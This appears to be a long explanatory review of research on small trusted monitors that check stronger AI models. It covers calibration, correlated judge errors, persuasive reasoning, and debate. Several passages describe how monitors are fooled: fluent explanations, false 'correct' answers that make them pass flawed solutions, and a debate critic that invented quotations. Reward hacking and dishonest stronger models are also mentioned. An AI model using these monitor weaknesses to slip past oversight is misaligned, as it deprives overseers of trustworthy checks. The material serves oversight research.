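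A later version uses the model's internal state as the query, so the facts no longer have to fit a fixed format. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Co-LMLM* that a model with 360 million parameters matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a test of short factual questions. Every entry in its memory is readable text with a link to its source. An operator could therefore see which facts a monitor had retrieved and correct an outdated entry without retraining the monitor.

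Other designs keep the knowledge in parameters but load only a few of them at a time. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) grouped training documents by subject and gave each group its own block of parameters. The model fetches only the blocks that match the question. In a test on the atomic numbers of the elements, a model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right for the elements that training text mentions least, and 83% when it fetched about 10% more parameters from memory. Each block trains only on documents about similar subjects, so training on other subjects is less likely to erase rare facts.

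In Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, the model uses the last two or three word fragments to find an entry in a large table. When Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) switched off the table in a trained model in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, the model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. In a separate speed test, adding a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion slowed the model by less than 3%, even with the table in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor.

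These tables still have a finite capacity, but their extra parameters take much less computation to use than those in an ordinary model. The tables are also harder to correct than a readable database. *EngramEdit* (2026) points out that Engram finds entries by word sequence rather than by fact, so updating a single fact requires a special method, which the paper provides.

The papers on external memory study models that answer questions or write text, not monitors. Engram's results suggest that external memory can also improve reasoning, so operators who want a trusted monitor to gain knowledge without becoming much more capable in other ways shouldn't assume that external memory will do this. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU's exam questions and 5.0 points higher on a test of general reasoning than a model of the same total size without the table. Cheng and colleagues think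 the table frees the early layers from reconstructing common phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning.

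## Does it help to abstain or to ask a second model?

Abstaining and asking a second model both help, but their benefit is limited when the monitor lacks the relevant facts. A monitor can abstain, or decline to give a verdict, when its confidence is low, but it often has high confidence in claims it has made up. A second monitor can catch errors that the first one misses, but two small models usually lack many of the same obscure facts.

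Operators also need to follow an abstention with a search or a review by a stronger model or a person. If the museum's profile goes out anyway when the monitor declines to judge the founding year, abstaining has the same effect as accepting the date.

### How to measure a monitor's uncertainty

The simplest way is to ask the monitor how confident it is, for example as a percentage. Operators can also look at the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. If it gives "True" a probability p and "False" the rest, the entropy of its verdict is:

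H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the monitor is certain and one bit when it is evenly split. A monitor that assigns 95% probability to "True" has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and one that assigns 60% has an entropy of 0.97 bits.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often its answers disagree. This works without access to the probabilities, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity sometimes train a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether the model's answer is wrong.

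A threshold turns any of these scores into a decision. Suppose the operator accepts a verdict if its entropy is below 0.4 bits and orders a search otherwise. If a monitor puts 60% on 1931, the wrong founding year for the museum, the operator will order a search, which may find the true date. But the error will be accepted without a search if the monitor puts 95% on 1931.

### A method with a limit on errors

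*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses entropy and two thresholds:

1. The judge reads a question and an answer and gives a verdict from memory. If the entropy is at or below the first threshold, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question and gives the judge the top three results. If the entropy of its new verdict is at or below the second threshold, that verdict stands.
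3. Otherwise, the judge abstains and the system marks the item for a person to review.

The operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts, say 10%. To set the thresholds, the researchers ran the memory step and the search step on 1,000 questions with known answers, a process called calibration. For each pair of thresholds, they counted the accepted verdicts and the errors among them.

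The observed error rate may be low by luck, so the researchers used a standard upper bound on the true rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound. With 10 errors in 200 accepted verdicts, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 8%. Even a judge with no observed errors needs 59 accepted verdicts to meet a 5% limit, because a judge that was wrong 5% of the time would get 59 in a row right with probability 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. Among the threshold pairs whose upper bound met the limit, they chose the one that accepted the most verdicts.

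The formal guarantee covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Choosing the best of many pairs after seeing the results makes it more likely that the chosen pair met the error limit by chance, so the paper also provides a stricter version that corrects for the search. With a 20% error limit, the correction cut the share of accepted verdicts from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts. The main experiments did not use it, and the average error rate still stayed within the limit for every combination of judge, answering model and question set.

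The drawback was a large number of abstentions. The table shows how often the largest judge, Qwen3-14B, could give a verdict on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Question set | 5% error limit | 10% limit | 20% limit | 20% limit, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 46% | 100% | 84% |
| PopQA | 0% | 4% | 77% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 7% | 53% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 51% | 12% |

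A 20% error limit is lenient, since the judge's verdicts with search results on TriviaQA were right 82% of the time even without abstentions. At a 5% limit, the judge had to abstain on nearly everything outside TriviaQA.

Smaller judges also relied more on search. With a 20% limit on TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of cases from memory, while Qwen3-4B settled 9% and had to search for the rest.

Asking a judge to reconsider its verdict helps much less than giving it search results. When Qwen3-8B judged HotpotQA answers from memory, it could give a verdict on 5% of them within the 20% limit. Having it assess its own first verdict raised this to 7%, and search results raised it to 74%. However, the search prompt with the results left blank reached 57%, so much of the gain on this question set came from the prompt rather than the evidence. The judge may reject more answers when the results are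 blank, which would help if most of the answers are wrong.

### When the error limit no longer holds

The guarantee assumes that new claims come from the same mix as the calibration set. Suppose a monitor's accepted verdicts are wrong 2% of the time on familiar subjects and 20% of the time on obscure ones. If a tenth of the accepted verdicts in calibration concern obscure subjects, the overall error rate is:

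0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

This meets a 5% limit. If users then start asking for profiles of small museums, and half of the accepted verdicts concern obscure subjects, the rate rises to 11% even though the monitor and its thresholds have not changed.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a shift of this kind. When the mix moved towards harder questions, a single threshold for all questions exceeded its error limit in 31% to 39% of trials. Separate thresholds by subject and difficulty kept errors at or near the limit, but the model answered fewer questions (48% instead of 85% in a related comparison).

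Changes to the monitor itself can have the same effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studied eight small models and found that changing the rounding of their parameters or the randomness of their output after calibration could make them much less reliable than the calibration suggested. An operator who calibrates a monitor at full precision and then deploys a 4-bit version should therefore recalibrate the deployed version. The operator should also recalibrate when the stronger model changes, since a new model makes different errors.

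Changes in search results did less harm in one test. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated the searches for two question sets about three months after calibration. Of all the pages returned in either round, fewer than half appeared in both, but the error rates stayed within their limits.

Choosing which error rate to limit is a problem for monitors even when nothing changes. The limit applies to all accepted verdicts, so if only 2% of claims are false, a monitor that confidently passes every claim meets a 5% limit but catches none of the false ones. An operator who wants to limit misses should calibrate on false claims alone and measure what share of them the monitor passes.

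### Confident mistakes

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* gives an example of a confident confabulation. Qwen3-14B had to judge the answer "Chad" to a question about which North African country had a plain green flag. Judging from memory, it accepted the answer and explained that Chad's flag is a solid green rectangle. It corrected itself after seeing search results that pointed to Libya's former flag. But in normal operation, a low-entropy mistake would not trigger a search.

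Confident mistakes are common. *HACK* (2025) found that when models answered a question wrongly despite knowing the correct answer, 9% to 43% of those wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Guo and Li's theorem implies that checkers short of memory also make confident mistakes.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares errors that change from one attempt to the next with errors that a model repeats every time. It counts an error as repeated if the model's 15 extra answers to the question all have the same meaning as the original. The table shows how well several methods detected errors by Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance.

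| Method | Changing errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same probe, plus one on a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Disagreement among samples was the best method that needs no training, but it was almost useless for repeated errors, which by definition produce no disagreement. Larger models made fewer errors that changed between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models.

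Inviting a model to admit ignorance can make it express doubt much more often. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters the same questions in many wordings. They classed an error as a confabulation only if the model never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt. At first, 36% of errors were confabulations. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4%, because the models now expressed doubt at least once about most of the other errors.

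The remaining confabulations were hard to detect. Seven uncertainty-based methods missed 50% of them on average, compared with 34% of the larger group before the instruction, although results varied widely between methods. Methods that used the model's internal activity detected confabulations best, and those that used its stated confidence did worst.

These studies tested models on their own answers rather than on verdicts about another model's claims. The results probably carry over to monitors to some extent, because the entropy of a verdict is also calculated from word probabilities.

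### When two monitors make the same mistake

A second monitor offers a way to catch mistakes that the first one makes confidently. Suppose each of two monitors misses 40% of errors, and the operator investigates anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, the figure stays at 40%. In general, for a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between the misses:

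both miss = m² + ρ m(1 − m) = 0.16 + 0.24ρ

A second monitor can also raise the false alarm rate. If each monitor wrongly flags 10% of sound items, the pair will wrongly flag between 10% (if their false alarms overlap completely) and 19% (if they are independent).

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested whether models share mistakes by comparing their wrong answers on 400 questions about rare facts. When two versions of a model with the same underlying weights were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 30% to 55% of the time. For models from different developers, the median rate was zero and the mean was 2%. Exceptions included Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which matched four other developers' models 36% to 50% of the time, perhaps because its training included text that other models had written. Many of these comparisons rest on only 10 to 70 questions.

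*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found much more overlap. It compared 130 models on difficult multiple-choice questions, using a score that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two of 71 models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices.

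Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A multiple-choice question usually offers only a few wrong answers, and one is often more tempting than the rest because it follows from a common misunderstanding. But a model that doesn't know when a town was founded could guess any of hundreds of years, so another developer's model is unlikely to guess the same one.

This makes agreement between two models useful evidence about a rare fact, provided neither is given the claim first. Suppose two models recall the founding years of the same 40 museums out of 100 and make up years for the other 60. If their made-up years match 2% of the time, the models will agree on about 41 museums and be right about 40 of them. If they share weights and their made-up years match half the time, they will agree on 70 museums and be wrong about 30 of them.

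A monitor, however, usually has to judge whether a given claim is true. Two monitors that would have invented different founding years for the museum can still both accept a claim that it was founded in 1931. The fact that two models rarely invent the same answer therefore doesn't show that their verdicts are independent.

Studies of verdicts find substantial overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. The effective number of independent votes from k judges is:

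k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern in product labelling for online shops, where 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open ones. The next table shows what these correlations would mean for two monitors that each miss 40% of errors.

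| Pair of judges | Correlation of errors | Errors both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 16% |
| Leading model and small open model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 18% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 24% |
| Average pair among nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 25% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 29% |
| Leading models, three developers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 29% |
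| Identical | 1 | 40% |

None of these tasks depends mainly on rare facts, and a second small monitor may help less on tasks that do. On tier 5 of Li's questions, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B together answered at most about 20% correctly, compared with 66% for Claude Sonnet 5 alone. So for obscure facts, an operator would gain more from one larger model than from several small ones.

The second model should also differ from the one that wrote the claim. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. Goel and colleagues found that judges without reference answers favoured models that made similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, compared with 67%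 of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

### What it costs to pass cases on

Suppose a small monitor costs 0.1 cents per item and a stronger model costs 2 cents. A person paid $30 an hour who spends three minutes on each item costs $1.50. These are invented prices, but they show how quickly human review comes to dominate the bill. For 1,000 items, including $1 for the monitor:

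| Share passed on | To a stronger model | To a person | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | $76 | 2.5 hours |
| 30% | $7 | $451 | 15 hours |

Checking all 1,000 items without the monitor would cost $20 with the stronger model and $1,500 with a person. The stronger model is much cheaper than a person even when it reviews 30% of cases, but relying on it brings back the trust problem that led the operator to use a small monitor.

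The value of the extra review depends on whether the monitor is uncertain about the faults it would miss. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 items are faulty and the monitor would miss 8 of them. If the 300 items it is least certain about include 6 of those 8, a reviewer who recognises every fault will find them at a cost of $75 each. If the monitor is equally confident about its misses and the other items, the 300 reviewed will include only 2.4 of the misses on average, at a cost of about $188 each.

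Abstaining on only 5% of cases may not be realistic for obscure subjects. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Qwen3-14B worked under a 10% error limit. Even after searching the web, it abstained on 54% of the Llama model's answers in TriviaQA and on 93% to 96% of the Llama model's answers in the other three datasets.

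## Can the stronger model's own explanations fill the gap?

An explanation from the stronger model helps a monitor when the monitor can check part of it, such as a calculation, a contradiction or a quotation from a trusted text. It rarely makes up for a missing fact, because it usually depends on other facts the monitor doesn't know either. A fluent explanation can also make a small judge more likely to accept a wrong answer.

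Suppose the monitor requests an explanation for the profile's claim that the button museum opened in 1931. The stronger model's explanation might be that the museum opened in 1931, the year of the Wall Street crash. A monitor with no knowledge of the museum may still have learned that the crash was in 1929, which would be a reason to doubt the claim. But the explanation might instead be that Edith Orlow left her buttons to the town in 1930 and the museum opened the following spring. That account is consistent, and checking it would require knowledge of Edith Orlow's will, which is even more obscure than the museum.

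A second model that argued for 1926 would at least alert the monitor to a dispute. But if both models' explanations were equally consistent, the monitor would still have no good way to choose between them.

### Reasoning that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), ten models judged answers to 500 search queries from Natural Questions, with and without the reasoning behind each answer. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23% were right. The table gives rates for six of the judges, calculated from the paper's figures. The first number in each cell is for the answer alone, and the second is for the answer with its reasoning.

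| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% | 56% → 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 67% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 68% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 81% → 74% |

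All seven of the weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, but only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved its balanced accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 76% to 84% in plain accuracy, but it also rejected far more right answers. Because most of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected all of them would have been right 77% of the time.

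When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers instead, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted wrong answers more often after reading the reasoning. This setup is closer to a monitor's usual situation, in which the writer is the more capable model.

When asked who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B began its reasoning by placing the song on the wrong album and went on to name the wrong woman. Weak judges accepted the answer, but a judge with knowledge of the band's albums could have noticed the early mistake. In another example, the model answered that Toyota came to the United States in 1958, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources give 1957, the correct year. Strong judges rejected that answer. Reasoning can therefore expose an error if expressions of doubt remain in the text.

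How smoothly the reasoning reads also affects the judges' verdicts. When the researchers inserted true but irrelevant statements into it, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer.

A judge's overall accuracy can rise even as it catches fewer wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems where 94% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning, but the number of wrong answers it caught fell from 18 of 30 to 4.

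### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater first judges each answer without its explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. The rater then sees the explanations, and the score is the average share of correct verdicts across the groups:

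score = ¼ (wrong, first accepted + wrong, first rejected + right, first rejected + right, first accepted)

As with balanced accuracy, guessing or accepting everything scores 0.5.

Three small models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated the explanations. Explanations by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.73 to 0.78 on mathematics but only 0.63 to 0.69 on two sets of knowledge questions. A rater can recheck a calculation from the explanation alone, but a factual explanation consists of further claims that also need checking.

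Explanations from more accurate models generally scored lower, mainly because raters were worse at catching those models' wrong answers. This may be partly because stronger models get only the harder questions wrong. Training also had an effect. Before one 8-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs of better and worse responses, its explanations led raters to catch 72% of the wrong answers they had first accepted. After the training, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made the explanations more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

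In a smaller test with 40 mathematics answers, explanations raised the raters' accuracy from 55% to 85%. Letting the raters reason without an explanation also raised it to 85%, so the explanations mostly supplied reasoning that the raters could have done themselves. Nineteen students did slightly worse with explanations (81%) than without (84%).

Rewriting explanations in simpler or more structured language, or making them sound less certain, did not reliably help. For mathematics, it helped to compare the explanation with the model's other attempts and point out where they disagreed. That did not work consistently for factual questions, but having Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each factual claim and mark the doubtful ones raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. This improvement came from Sonnet's knowledge, which the original explanation didn't contain.

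### Finding a flawed step

Written reasoning should be most useful when the mistake is in the reasoning itself. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this with 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. They left out questions that mainly required recalling a fact. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps.

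Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models debated where the first false step was in each of the 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which labels came from people.

Eight monitors read the solutions, first without the correct final answer. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 53% to 84%, with Claude Fable 5 the best and four of the eight below 60%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which knows unusually many facts for its size, flagged nearly 95% of the solutions, sound and faulty alike. Supplying the correct answer raised the average from 64% to 80%, but the gain depended on the kind of solution. (The table's first two rows are calculated from reported averages.)

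| Solutions | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 83 | about 65% | about 95% |
| Right final answer, but a false step | 24 | 52% | 44% |
| No error | 130 | 35% | 24% |

A monitor that has the correct answer can flag a solution with a wrong final answer without reading the argument. Flagging only those solutions would give a balanced accuracy of 89% on this set, higher than the monitors' average. Monitors showed no sign of benefiting from the correct answer when a solution reached it despite a false step. They did slightly worse on these solutions, though the drop could be due to chance. Most of the 24 errors in these solutions were minor, and only two undermined the argument for the final answer.

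Having the answer helped the monitors somewhat in locating false steps. They named the exact first false step in 38% of faulty solutions with the answer, compared with 26% without it. But they also pointed more often to a step after the first error, as one would expect if they worked backwards from the wrong result.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false answers labelled as correct. When the false answer matched a faulty solution's conclusion, the share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had found the exact false step unaided, it passed the solution after seeing the false answer. Even Fable 5's flag rate fell from 83% without an answer to 19% with the false one.

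A false answer that conflicted with a sound solution had the opposite effect, raising the flag rate by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor blamed a sound step in the middle of the reasoning. A precise complaint is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has checked the argument.

A test can easily miss this problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a monitor had to judge whether a false expert endorsement had changed a model's answer. It was given the question, the model's reasoning, its final answer and the correct answer, and it classified all 22 cases correctly. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because the model chose the endorsed wrong option in every case where the endorsement changed its answer and the correct option in every other case. The perfect score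 therefore doesn't show that the reasoning helped the monitor.

Having the relevant information didn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of its security and a reference answer. The jury's detailed verdicts matched human labels on 42% of one model's analyses, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory before copying the text. But the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the claimed overflow can't happen. These functions are common, so the error was probably a failure to apply knowledge rather than a lack of it.

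### Debate when the judge can't see the text

In 2018, researchers proposed debate as a method of oversight, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Early support came from reading tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A tool confirmed which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. Language-model judges chose the right answer of two 48% of the time without help and 76% of the time after a debate. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

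The baseline for comparison was "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The model argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judges scored 54% and 78%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people judge such exchanges, many of their errors arise because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

Khan and colleagues point out that without the verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out. They add that a model may have knowledge in its parameters that it can't easily cite. In a debate about the button museum, the monitor couldn't check either side's claims unless one side could quote a trusted source, and then the monitor could read the source itself.

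### Debate when the judge simply knows less

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated tasks in which only the debaters could read an article from tasks in which everyone had the same information and the judge usually differed from the debaters only in being a weaker model. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the debating. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

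| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same information for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate did not help Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, even when the article was hidden from it. Every judge did best when it read the article directly.

In practice, a model usually argues for the answer it would choose itself. Kenton and colleagues studied consultancies of this kind and found that the model's wrong choices convinced judges about as easily as its right ones. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

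*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
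| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

Gemma 3 4B started with considerable relevant knowledge and ended at about chance. The two other small open models and Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy, but their drops were not statistically significant. People improved the most, but the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half began with a false general belief, which left plenty of room to improve. Language models can judge debates better than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after debates on contested facts, compared with 70.1% for people.

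Debate helps some judges but not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that it helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of taking them on trust. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model gave an answer, another criticised it, and the weaker model judged.

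Debate helped in three of the five pairs, mostly by making judges reject more wrong answers. It did not help when Qwen3-4B or gpt-oss-20b was the judge. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20b had checked the answer for itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The conditions plausibly explain these results, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The tasks also let a judge test an objection by working through an example, which isn't possible for a fact such as a founding year.

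A single objection from the critic produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports, by contrast, that when models were trained through debate, a deliberately weakened judge benefited from an extra turn in which the first model answered its critic, and came close to the accuracy reached with a normal judge. But it also describes a critic that routinely made up quotations instead of addressing the mathematics, and a judge that was easily swayed. A program could catch invented quotations by searching the original text, as the tool in the reading tests did.

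Another approach asks the stronger models to settle their disagreement before the judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models identify the exact point on which they differed and allowed either to change its answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Leaving out small terms, their analysis gives:

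judge's accuracy ≈ P(both models end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. Suppose the models agree on the right answer 50% of the time, agree on a wrong one 20% of the time and still disagree in the other 30%. A judge that flips a coin over disagreements then scores 50% + 30% × ½ = 65%, although it has checked nothing. In a standard debate, where neither side may concede, the same judge would score 50%.

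Much of the gain can therefore come from the stronger models correcting each other. When both give the same wrong answer, a judge that follows their agreement will accept it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that dishonest models would leave their method as vulnerable as debate. An operator who chose a small trusted monitor because they doubted the stronger model's honesty can't make that assumption.
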